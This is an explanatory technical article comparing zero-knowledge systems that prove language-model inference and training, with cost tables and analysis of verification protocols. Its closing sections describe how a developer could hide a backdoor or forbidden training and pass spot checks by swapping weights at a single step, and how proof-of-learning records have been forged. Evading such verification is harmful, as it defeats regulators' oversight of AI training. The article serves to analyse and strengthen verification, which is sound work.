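Most of the figures in the table come from the builders of the systems, who each used their own hardware. The ZKML figures, the GPT-2 figures for zkLLM and the first row for zkGPT come from the comparison in *NanoZK*. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, reran zkGPT on a larger machine. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes a different way to check inference, gives the times for two models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The VerInf figure comes from Anthropic, as reported by Infobae, and the figures for the start-up Attestable are the company's own, as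 collected in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Dashes mark missing figures.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Whole inference proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2 | processor, 32 threads | 67 min | 7.8 KB | – | one run |
| zkLLM (2024) | GPT-2 | one A100 chip | 15.8 s | 126 KB | – | disputed |
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion weights | one A100 chip | 803 s, plus 986 s to commit | – | – | disputed |
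| Chen and colleagues' compiler (2025) | LLaMA-2, 7 billion weights | – | 2,646 s per token | – | – | – |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | processor, 32 threads | 21.8 s | 101 KB | – | partly, for one token |
| zkGPT, run again (2026) | GPT-2, 64 tokens | processors, 192 cores | 147.7 s | 109 KB | 0.33 s | partly, for one token |
| zkComposer (2026) | GPT-2, 64 tokens | processors, 192 cores | 30.6 s | 269 KB | 0.27 s | same coverage as zkGPT |
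| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | – | 174 tokens per minute | – | 1 to 3.7 s | yes, every token |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | – | 86 tokens per minute | – | 1 to 3.7 s | yes, every token |
| NanoZK, measured (2026) | one block of width 128 | one processor | 94 s | 5.7 KB | 1.7 s | no, one block |
| NanoZK, projected (2026) | GPT-2 | 12 graphics chips | about 2 min | 83 KB | about 30 s | all 12 blocks |
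| VerInf (by 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | – | 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens | – | – | – |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | one H100 chip | 53 to 77 tokens per second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | 0.16 to 0.65 s | not independently checked |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | one H100 chip, 24 processor cores | 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | 17 s | one reply token in the main test, every reply token in another |

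The slower of the two zkGPT runs took almost seven times as long, although it had far more cores. Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT's prover stops getting faster beyond 16 threads because the additional threads wait for memory. Their figure also includes the time to commit to the weights, which a provider could do once in advance, so the two figures may not measure quite the same work.

On the same 192-core machine, running GPT-2 on the 64 tokens without a proof took 94.55 milliseconds, so proving with zkGPT took about 1,560 times as long. Memory was also a problem, as the prover used 240.5 GB for 64 tokens and 532.4 GB for 256.

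Proving a 2,000-token answer from a large model would take far too long for a chat service, though much less time than the estimate *DiFR* repeats, which is about 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proofs at zkLLM's speed. That estimate multiplies both of zkLLM's times by 2,000, but the provider needs to commit to the weights only once, and a prover can certify all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass, as DeepProve does.

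### Newer systems for small models

DeepProve is the first system in the table whose builders report proofs for complete answers. At its measured speeds, proving a 500-token answer would take about three minutes for GPT-2 and almost six minutes for Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. Gailly and colleagues say these speeds are 20 to 60 times faster than those of earlier systems. Dividing the work among several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute.

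zkComposer cuts a proof into parts that the prover can work on at the same time. GPT-2 has 12 blocks, so Sanjaya and colleagues made 12 smaller proofs. Commitments to the numbers that pass from each block to the next link these proofs, as in *NanoZK*. The boundary commitments add only 1% to 3% to the work, and the proving time falls from 147.7 to 30.6 seconds because cores that zkGPT left idle now have something to do. The overhead is still about 320.

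Splitting the text as well as the blocks made zkComposer up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT. If memory matters more than time, the prover can make the smaller proofs one after another, which reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1.

*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of proving an answer by type of operation. Each operation has its own reusable proof method, and a developer combines these methods to fit a particular model, which should make new designs easier to support. Yang and colleagues report that their proofs are smaller and take less computation to check than those of earlier systems. The proofs also need no back-and-forth between prover and verifier.

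The figures in *NanoZK* need more caution because some are projections rather than measurements. Its author, Zhaohui Wang, used one processor with 64 GB of memory and no graphics chip. He measured complete proofs for single blocks in which each token is a row of up to 128 numbers, compared with 768 in GPT-2. With rows of 256 numbers, a proof of the whole block needed more memory than the machine had. Wang could still prove the block's two parts separately, and the attention part took 184 seconds.

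He estimated the time for GPT-2 by assuming that a graphics chip would do the main step 15 to 30 times faster than his processor. This gives about 68 seconds per block, or 14 minutes for all 12 blocks in sequence. To get the two minutes in the table, he also assumed 12 chips working in parallel. Checking the result would take about 6 minutes on one thread.

One measured result is also puzzling. Wang reports that the part of a block after attention, which is mainly two large matrix products, takes 6.3 seconds to prove at every width from 64 to 768. At width 768 this part has about 4.7 million weights, 144 times as many as at width 64, but its circuit has the same 131,072 rows. The attention circuit needs about 2 million rows at width 128, where attention has only about 65,000 weights. A row can handle several numbers, so this doesn't prove that anything is wrong, but an evaluator should check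 the post-attention circuit for missing constraints before relying on its speed.

### FlashProve

Anthropic publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference before it published FlashProve. Its Frontier Red Team developed FlashProve with collaborators at the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that makes proof systems for blockchains. They tested it on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had compressed to four bits per weight.

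Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model processes each token with about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights, and the prover has to handle only those. The prover also loads the weights one layer at a time, so it needs only a single graphics chip with 80 GB of memory, in a computer with about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

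According to Help Net Security, a provider and a customer would use FlashProve as follows:

1. The provider commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes and is good for roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider has to do it again.
2. The customer downloads the commitment, a file of 6.5 MB.
3. The provider answers a request and makes a proof. At 110 tokens per second, a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 9 seconds.
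4. The customer downloads the proof, which is 18.78 MB for such a request, and checks it. This takes about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads or 21 seconds with one.

The preparation adds almost nothing per request when spread over 16 million requests, but the proofs are a bigger burden. Each is more than a hundred times larger than a zkGPT proof, and a million of them would fill almost 19 terabytes. Checking a proof takes longer than generating it, and using more threads barely speeds up the check. But the customer can check a proof without the weights or a graphics chip, whereas repeating the computation would require both and about 17 trillion multiplications.

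FlashProve appears to prove tokens more than 5,000 times faster than VerInf, the previous system for the same model, Maverick. According to Infobae, Anthropic's technical report states that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, or about 51 seconds per token. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and some of the difference may come from hardware.

FlashProve is still a research prototype. Ticong notes that Anthropic describes the code as unmaintained and has not announced plans to use it in its commercial Claude services.

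### What the factor of 72 refers to

Anthropic reports that FlashProve takes about 72 times as much graphics-chip time as ordinary serving across its test runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The ordinary run used vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, on eight H100 chips. It ran the same model in FP8, an eight-bit floating-point format.

A server first reads the prompt, which is fast because it processes many tokens at once. It then writes the answer one token at a time, which usually takes more chip time per token. Ticong reports that Anthropic compared FlashProve with the reading phase only, so the factor of 72 means that proving a text takes 72 times as long as reading it. Multiplying FlashProve's 110 tokens per second per chip by 72 gives an implied reading speed of about 7,900 tokens per second per chip.

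Reading is a reasonable baseline, since the prover also goes through a finished text in one pass. In Anthropic's main test, each proof checked only one generated token, so nearly all of the 1,024 tokens belonged to the prompt. Checking every token of the reply did not measurably change the speed.

But a provider has to write the reply as well as read the prompt. Suppose that writing a token takes five times as much chip time as reading one, and that a request has 512 tokens of prompt and 512 of reply. The ordinary run then takes as much chip time as reading 512 + 5 × 512 = 3,072 tokens, and the proof takes as much as reading 72 × 1,024 = 73,728. The proof therefore takes 24 times as much chip time as the ordinary run, a third of the published figure of 72. The factor of five is an assumption, and the true value depends on the server and how busy it is.

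### What proofs would add to a bill

If a provider proves a fraction f of its requests and the overhead is k, its bill for graphics chips grows to

1 + f × k

times the original. Proving 1% of requests at an overhead of 72 therefore adds 72% to the bill.

| Share of requests proved | Added cost at 72 | Added cost at 94 | Added cost at 24, as in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2% | 9.4% | 2.4% |
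| 1% | 72% | 94% | 24% |
| 10% | 720% | 940% | 240% |
| 100% | 7,200% | 9,400% | 2,400% |

These figures assume that the proved requests are of typical length. They leave out the cost of storing, sending and checking the proofs.

Few providers would accept a 72% higher bill to prove one request in a hundred. An evaluator who only wants to catch large-scale substitution can instead ask for a fixed number of proofs. For example, 300 spot checks would have a 95% chance of exposing a provider that uses a different model for 1% of requests. One H100 can generate these proofs in about 47 minutes, even if every request uses all 1,024 tokens. For a service with a million such requests per day, this would add about 2% to that day's bill.

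### What FlashProve cannot yet handle

The limit of 1,024 tokens, perhaps two pages of English, covers the prompt and the reply together. A customer who asks about a long contract or uses a model to edit a large program exceeds it. Running the same chip for longer will not be enough to raise the limit, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text 16 times as long requires about 256 times as many comparisons.

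FlashProve also works only with mixture-of-experts models, so a provider could not use it for a model that applies every weight to every token. It hides the weights but not the architecture, such as the number of layers and how they fit together. Meta had published Maverick's architecture along with its weights, so the test revealed nothing new. But a company with a secret architecture would have to disclose it to anyone who wants to check a proof. Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes might reveal something about the weights, a risk that this version does not address.

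The proof covers a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. A provider whose service uses floating-point arithmetic or random sampling can't simply add proofs to its existing answers.

### Why none of 192 ordinary replies matched

Anthropic tested how much the difference in arithmetic matters. Its researchers compared each token in 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's highest-scoring token at that position. According to Ticong, none of the replies matched at every position. The researchers compared only the scores and did not make full proofs for these replies.

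Small rounding differences are enough to cause this. Suppose the floating-point model scores one token 14.32 and another 14.31, while the integer model scores them 14.31 and 14.32. The two versions then pick different tokens. This can happen at any of the hundreds of tokens in a long reply. If the versions had a 98% chance of agreeing on each token, independently of the other tokens, a 400-token reply would match completely with probability 0.98^400, or about 0.03%. We would expect no complete matches among 192 such replies.

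So the result doesn't show that the integer model is worse or that anyone substituted a model. But under the strict rule, an honest provider who served the floating-point version would have failed on all 192 replies.

Making the floating-point server more predictable would not solve the problem, because its output could still differ from the integer model's. Engineers have made such servers give the same output however many requests they handle together, which slows them by about 20%. This only makes the floating-point model's output consistent from one run to the next.

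If the provider served the integer model to customers, the proof would cover the model they use. But the evaluator would have to test the integer model, since a result for the floating-point model may not carry over exactly. The provider would also have to give up random sampling.

FlashProve also offers a looser rule that accepts some tokens other than the highest-scoring one. An honest floating-point reply could then pass, depending on how the provider sets the limits. But the proof would show only that each token is plausible enough under the committed model, not how the text was produced. If the limits allow two tokens at 100 positions, an attacker could choose among 2^100 different passing replies. Replies from a cheaper model in the same family might also pass if it usually produces similar tokens. A customer would need to know the limits to judge how much assurance the proof gives.

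### What the Lean proofs cover

FlashProve comes with a fast C++ verifier for everyday use and a second verifier written in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and that the Lean verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem.

A soundness proof in Lean is a strong defence against missing constraints, which ordinary tests do not reveal. If an engineer forgot to check the remainder after a division, for example, the proof would fail at that step, as long as the theorem describes the division correctly.

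Help Net Security reports that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs) and that the team does not promise that all three match. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people have to read the theorem to see whether it is the one they wanted. The repository includes an interactive tool to help them. This human check matters more because Anthropic's own model, Claude, helped to optimise the system. According to Infobae, Anthropic included statements that humans can audit for this reason.

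The guarantees do not cover the C++ verifier. It agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, but it might still accept a kind of false proof that nobody has tried. In an important dispute, the customer could run the same proof through the slower Lean verifier.

The prover has no formal guarantees either. A faulty prover can't get a false statement past a sound verifier, so it doesn't endanger the customer. But it could leak information about the developer's weights if it left out some of the random numbers that mask them. Only an ordinary code review would find such a mistake.

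### Attestable's figures

Attestable announced its system on 11 August 2026, along with $20 million in funding. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company wrote that people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that it had solved the problem. It called its results alpha and named two limitations it considers temporary: a maximum of about 16,000 tokens and the use of integers for matrix products.

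Attestable reports proving 53 tokens per second on one H100 for a single text of 16,000 tokens, and 77 for four texts of 4,000 tokens each. Checking a proof takes less than a second. If these figures hold up, the system handles texts 16 times as long as FlashProve can, and its proofs are smaller and much faster to check.

But as of August, Attestable had published neither its code nor a soundness analysis, and according to Infobae, Anthropic's report in November still described the code as unpublished. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a false answer would fail the check. A prover's speed is poor evidence that it is sound, because leaving out constraints also makes a prover faster.

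FlashProve's 110 tokens per second look better than Attestable's 53 to 77, but a token means a different amount of work in each case. Maverick uses about 17 billion weights per token. If Gemma 4 uses all of its 31 billion, one can multiply the weights per token by the tokens per second to get a rough measure of the work:

- FlashProve: 17 × 110 = 1,870 billion weights per second
- Attestable, four shorter texts: 31 × 77 = 2,387 billion
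- Attestable, one long text: 31 × 53 = 1,643 billion

By this measure, Attestable is faster on the shorter texts and slightly slower on the long one. The measure leaves out attention, which takes more work per token in a long text, as the drop from 77 to 53 suggests. It also ignores the precision of the numbers and the chance each system allows of accepting a false proof. To find out which prover is faster, someone would have to run both on the same model, with the same text lengths and security level, and Attestable would have to give outsiders access to its prover.

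## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

A proof of inference links an answer from June to the weights the evaluator tested in March, but it doesn't show how the developer got those weights. The developer may also want to prove that it trained the model only on licensed text, or that the training stayed below a legal threshold for computation, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of about 10^25 arithmetic operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk. As Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, regulators have to rely on developers' own reports.

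A proof of training shows that running a stated procedure on committed data produced a committed model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) found relatively few publications on such proofs. Many of the methods it reviewed assume the verifier can see the model and the data.

### Why training is harder to prove than inference

Training starts with random weights and repeats the same step many times. In each step, the program runs the model on a batch of examples (the forward pass) and compares the outputs with the correct ones. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error (the backward pass). A rule called the optimiser uses the resulting numbers, or gradients, to adjust the weights. A large model may take a million steps.

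Each matrix product in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass, so proving a training step covers about three times as much multiplication as proving the forward pass alone. The proof also has to cover the optimiser. Adam, a common choice, keeps two running averages for every weight and uses a division and a square root to update the weight. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 TB of chip memory in total. The prover fits on an 80 GB chip only because it handles one layer at a time.

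Proofs of inference can reuse one commitment to the weights, but during training the weights change at every step, so each step needs a new one. The inference system zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to 13 billion weights. At that speed, the commitments for a million steps would take one chip 31 years, not including the time to generate the proofs.

Training also needs more precise numbers. Suppose a weight is 0.37 and the optimiser wants to raise it by 0.0001. If the prover stores weights in units of 0.01, as in the earlier example of quantisation, the weight stays at 37 units and the model doesn't learn. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) states that training is harder to quantise than inference and involves orders of magnitude more computation and input data.

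The order of the data also matters. Take a model with a single weight w, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example it sees. If the examples are 1 and then 0, w moves to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If they are 0 and then 1, w stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. A developer who could choose the order afterwards would have some control over the result, so the procedure has to fix the order in advance, usually with a committed random seed.

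### The statement for one gradient step

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, list the equations for a simple network with L layers. Three of them also built zkLLM. The activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If A₀ is the batch of inputs, Y the correct outputs and W₁ to W_L the weights, the forward pass is

Z_ℓ = A_{ℓ−1} W_ℓ and A_ℓ = ReLU(Z_ℓ),

where the last layer has no ReLU. The backward pass starts with the error at the output and passes it down:

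G_L = Z_L − Y, and G_ℓ = G_{ℓ+1} W_{ℓ+1}ᵀ, with zeros wherever Z_ℓ was negative.

(The small ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places.) With the simplest optimiser and a learning rate η, the new weights are

W′_ℓ = W_ℓ − η A_{ℓ−1}ᵀ G_ℓ.

For step t, the prover claims to know weights W, a batch and new weights W′ such that:

- W matches the commitment C_t, and W′ matches the next commitment, C_{t+1};
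- the batch consists of the examples that the committed seed selects for step t from the committed dataset;
- all the equations hold.

With Adam, the commitments also have to cover the running averages.

A network with two weights is small enough to follow by hand. The input is 2, the correct output is 1, the weights are 3 and 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.01.

| Part of the step | Calculation | Result |
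|---|---|---|
| First layer | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| ReLU | 6 is positive and stays | 6 |
| Second layer | 6 × 0.5 | 3 |
| Error | 3 − 1 | 2 |
| Gradient for the second weight | 6 × 2 | 12 |
| Error passed back | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |
| ReLU, backwards | 6 was positive, so the 1 stays | 1 |
| Gradient for the first weight | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| New first weight | 3 − 0.01 × 2 | 2.98 |
| New second weight | 0.5 − 0.01 × 12 | 0.38 |

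The new weights turn the input 2 into about 2.26, which is closer to 1 than the old output of 3. If the prover claimed that the second weight had become 0.36, the last equation would fail.

The sum-check protocol suits the matrix products but not ReLU, which involves a comparison. Sun and colleagues have the prover commit to the absolute value and the sign of each number that enters ReLU. In this example, the absolute value is 6 and the sign is 1, meaning positive. Multiplying the absolute value by the sign gives ReLU's output, and multiplying the error from above by the same sign gives the error to pass down. For −6, the sign and both results would be 0. The prover must also show that each sign is 0 or 1 and that each absolute value is in the allowed range.

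Because these commitments fix the numbers on both sides of every ReLU, the prover no longer has to prove the layers in order. She can stack the same operation from many layers and training steps and prove it once for the whole stack, even though training itself has to go step by step.

Sun and colleagues tested this on a network with eight hidden layers and about 10 million weights, trained to classify small images in batches of 64. On one A100 chip, a proof that followed the original order took 49 seconds per step. Stacking the layers within one step reduced this to 6.2 seconds, and stacking 16 steps reduced it to 0.84 seconds per step. The reported time of less than a second per update therefore applies only when the prover handles many steps together. Larger stacks didn't make proving faster, but they cut the verifier's time from 0.84 seconds per step for stacks of 16 to 0.19 seconds for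 stacks of 1,024.

### Joining the steps into one proof

A run with a million steps would still produce about a thousand stacks of 1,024 steps, each with its own proof. Recursion can combine them into one. A verifier is a computer program, so a prover can prove that the verifier would accept an earlier proof. The proof for step t then covers two claims:

1. There is a valid proof that C_{t−1} resulted from t − 1 correct steps, starting from C₀.
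2. The step from C_{t−1} to C_t is correct.

Together they imply that C_t resulted from t correct steps. The person who checks the last proof doesn't need any of the earlier ones.

Kaizen, which Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, works this way. Its proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of training steps. But recursion only shortens what the verifier receives. The prover still has to prove every step, as well as prove that the verifier's checks were carried out correctly.

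Recursion also weakens the theoretical guarantee. The recursive circuit has to compute the hash function that replaces the verifier's random numbers, and the standard security proof doesn't directly cover this case. The attack by Khovratovich and colleagues also needed a computation that includes the hash, but the attacker had to be able to choose that computation. A verifier can prevent this choice by requiring a fixed, public training program.

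### From logistic regression to language models

Sanjam Garg and colleagues built one of the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that, for a model with about 1,000 weights, the commitment took 3,690 seconds, the proof took 600 seconds, and the proof file was 350 MB. They give two different sources for these figures, a new run on their own hardware and the original paper.

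Kaizen extended proofs of training to neural networks a year later. It takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights. zkDL takes under a second per step for a network with about as many weights, but the two times are not directly comparable because VGG-11 applies each of its filters at many positions in the image, and Kaizen's time includes linking the proof of each step to all the earlier ones.

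For language models, developers of proof systems have started with fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that adapts a finished model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the addition can be the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix. Together these have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the original's 16.8 million. Because the original weights are frozen, the prover commits to them once and doesn't have to commit to the whole model again at every step. *VeriLoRA* proves that the forward pass, the backward pass and the update were computed correctly, while hiding the weights and the training data.

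The figures for VeriLoRA and VFT, another system for LoRA, come from a review by Xia and colleagues. Taotao Wang co-wrote both that review and the VeriLoRA paper. The figures for Kaizen and for Garg and colleagues' system come from Liang and colleagues. These systems all used different hardware and security settings.

| System | Model | What the time covers | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
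| Garg and colleagues (2023) | logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | the whole training | 600 s, plus 3,690 s to commit | 30 s |
| zkDL (2023) | image classifier, 10 million weights | one step, proved alone | 6.2 s | 6.3 s |
| zkDL (2023) | same | one step, in a stack of 16 | 0.84 s | 0.84 s |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, 10 million weights | one step, joined to earlier ones | 882 s, plus 218 s to commit | 0.13 s |
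| VeriLoRA (2025) | language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | one LoRA step | 122 to 249 s, plus 156 to 554 s to commit | – |
| VFT | language model of unreported size | one LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 16.8 to 31.2 s on several chips | under 0.2 s |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | the loss on 512 tokens, no training step | 41 to 59 s, estimated | under 0.5 s |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | language model, 13 billion weights | same | 131 s, estimated | under 0.5 s |

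For a model with 13 billion weights, VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove each fine-tuning step on one A100 chip, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Fine-tuning for 1,000 steps would take about four minutes and proving it almost three days, which a company could accept for a product it updates once a month. Proving a million steps would take the same chip about eight years. Each step of full training would take even longer to prove because full training changes all the weights.

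### What zkLLMPoT proves

The name zkLLMPoT stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but the system doesn't prove any training steps. Liang and colleagues prove how well the finished model performs:

1. The verifier chooses a measure, normally the model's loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the tokens that actually come next.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
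3. The verifier chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer proves the loss of the committed weights on those texts, and the verifier checks that it falls within an agreed range.

Because the texts arrive after the commitment, the developer can't tune the weights to them. The proof covers one forward pass, so it takes the same amount of computation whether the model trained for a day or a year.

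Liang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which further training on biomedical texts reduced a model's loss on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99. This means the model's typical probability for the right token rose from about 27% to 37%. A verifier could detect a difference of that size. But a proof of the lower loss would also pass if the developer had stolen the weights, trained on private medical records, or used ten times as much computing power as it claimed. Such a proof would be of little use in enforcing a law that limits data or computing power.

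Liang and colleagues estimated the times in the table from individual operations rather than complete proofs. They timed each operation on synthetic numbers with the dimensions of real models, then added up the times according to how often each model uses each operation. They measured matrix products at every size, but interpolated the times for softmax and other nonlinear functions between the sizes they had measured. Softmax accounts for 56% to 64% of the total, so much of the estimate depends on interpolation. Committing to the weights takes a further 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for the largest model, but the developer has to do it only once.

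### Checking by retraining

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that takes much less computation, called proof-of-learning. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, records which data it used in between, and gives everything to the verifier. The verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the weights saved at the end. Repeating 1% of the run takes about 1% of the original computation. The method isn't zero-knowledge, since the verifier sees both the weights and the data.

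The verifier can ask only for a close match, because chips round differently from run to run. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a record that passes would take at least as much computation as honest training. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues reported forgeries that took less, made by altering training examples slightly so that invented sets of weights appeared to follow from one another. Congyu Fang and colleagues found in 2023 that simple changes to the verifier's settings stopped some of the earlier attacks, but they also developed attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works.

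Sun and colleagues also objected that proof-of-learning doesn't stop a developer who pays for a full training run and hides something in it, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. Proof-of-learning is meant to stop people who want to avoid the cost of training, such as a thief who claims to have trained a stolen model.

In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data to address the problem of hidden data. The developer commits to the random seed in advance, which makes it harder to start from weights trained elsewhere. The method also tests for overfitting. Models temporarily overfit to the most recent training data, so if a developer claims to have used a certain batch just before saving the weights, the saved model should do unusually well on it. Their tests caught all the attacks then known from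 research on proof-of-learning. But the verifier again needs the weights, and a small amount of secret extra data is harder to detect than a missing batch because the verifier doesn't know what to test for.

### A proposal for the largest training runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to combine spot checks of this kind with zero-knowledge proofs. It is for pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. The procedure would be:

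1. Before the run, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. The verifier commits to a random seed.
2. The verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer runs and proves one training step on them. This shows that the committed procedure describes a program that the developer's chips really run.
3. During the run, the chips hash six tables of intermediate results per layer at every step. The developer publishes the roots in a chain, so that it can't change earlier ones.
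4. A device on the network hashes the messages that pass between the machines.
5. Once the chain is final, the verifier reveals the seed, which determines which steps and which numbers to check. The developer repeats those computations from stored weights and proves that the selected numbers are right.

Without step 4, the developer could publish consistent hashes for a computation that was not part of the real training. The device gives the verifier an independent record for comparison. In the stricter version, the verifier owns the device. In the weaker version, the device is a network card that signs its own reports. The verifier can install this card more easily but has to trust it more.

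The comparison works only if the developer can repeat a step bit for bit. Normally it can't, because a chip adds numbers in whatever order its parts finish, and the order affects the rounding. Fixing the order slows training because some parts have to wait. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown for a Llama model with 7 billion weights trained on eight H100 chips. It was 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for texts of 8,192 tokens, mainly because of the backward pass through attention.

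The proofs would come from a zero-knowledge virtual machine. Most systems described so far use a circuit designed for a particular kind of model. A virtual machine instead uses one circuit for a simple processor and proves that this processor ran a given program correctly, so the same checking program can work for any model. The developer can also keep the architecture secret, apart from the number of layers and the approximate size, whereas FlashProve, Anthropic's inference prover, requires the architecture to be public.

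However, general-purpose processors are slow at floating-point arithmetic. One multiplication and addition takes about 1,000 cycles in the virtual machine. The proposal therefore adds special circuits for common operations, which need about 90 constraints for the same work. These circuits split each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and check that the chip rounded correctly. With three significant digits, for example, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 must round to 5.61. The proof then covers the numbers the chips produced, so it avoids the mismatch that made all 192 ordinary replies fail FlashProve's strict rule.

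Exact floating-point numbers also prevent the verifier from using Freivalds' shortcut for matrix products. The shortcut requires two ways of calculating the same result to agree, but with rounding they usually differ slightly even when the product is right. The verifier therefore checks individual entries. By the formula for spot checks, 4,605 random entries have a 10^−20 probability of missing an error that affects 1% of a matrix. If the error affects 0.1% of the entries, the same certainty requires 46,052 checks.

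### 2 to 10% or 500,000 times?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. For comparison, they cite an overhead of roughly 500,000 times from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). On a $100 million training budget, their method would add $2 million to $10 million, while the 500,000-fold overhead would come to $50 trillion if it applied to the whole budget.

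The two figures measure different things. The larger figure is for proving training with earlier zero-knowledge methods. The smaller figure covers the work the developer has to do during the run so that a verifier can check parts of it later. It excludes the proofs, whose overhead Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate separately.

| Item | Share of a $100 million budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training repeatable | 1.6 to 8.2% | measured on a 7-billion-weight model |
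| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5 to 1.5% | estimated |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps | under 0.1% | estimated |
| Proofs for the verifier's spot checks | about 0.33% | estimated |

The proofs are cheap because there are few of them. The $326,000 estimate is for a run of 100,000 steps. It covers 10,000 checks of single operations at $12 each, 600 checks of one or more layers, and only ten checks of a full step at about $14,000 each. Proving every step at that price would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget, and even then the verifier would check only a sample of the numbers in each step.

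The estimated cost of a full step may also be too low, because it assumes 2,048 tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with batches of up to 16 million tokens. Checking a whole batch as densely would cost thousands of times as much. A verifier would more likely check a few small parts of the batch, which would cost less but leave most of the step unchecked.

Storage could also cost more. One copy of the weights takes 810 GB, so copies from the last 100 steps take 81 TB. If the verifier wants to choose steps from the whole run after it ends, the developer would have to keep 100,000 copies, or 81,000 TB, unless it can recreate them exactly from occasional backups. If the developer can do neither, the verifier has to choose steps during the run.

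### What remains to be built

Nobody has built the system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass. They know of no zero-knowledge proof of it in native floating-point arithmetic for a full language model, and they write that a fundamental obstacle to such a proof would force them to redesign the protocol. They think a working demonstration is possible within about 36 months, versus six to ten years for chips designed for verification.

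The 8.2% may also be too low for the largest runs. Developers often split each matrix among the chips in one machine, which must then constantly add their partial results together. The repeatable settings that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested for this step reduced the speed of communication between the chips by 64% to 89%. They propose writing a faster program for it. The network device can't observe this traffic because it never leaves the machine.

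The proposal also leaves out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say both are increasingly important for the most capable models. Since FlashProve works only for mixture-of-experts models, a developer couldn't currently use it and the proposal on the same model.

Honest developers could also fail the checks. Chips make random, unreported errors about once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so a run of 10 million chip-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 of them. If the verifier checked a computation affected by one, the developer couldn't reproduce the published value, and the verifier would have no direct way to tell the error from cheating.

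### How a single false step could get through

Spot checks are as weak against rare cheating in training as they are against rare cheating in answers to customers. If only one training step in 100,000 is false, checking 1,000 steps has about a 1% chance of finding it.

A developer could hide forbidden training with a single false step. It could secretly train a model on forbidden data, swap in that model's weights at step 60,000, and follow the rules for the rest of the run. All the other steps would pass, because each correctly continues from the one before. The network device wouldn't expose the swap either, because the new weights would match the new commitments. To rule this out, the verifier would need proofs of every step, combined recursively, or a separate check that consecutive commitments contain similar weights.

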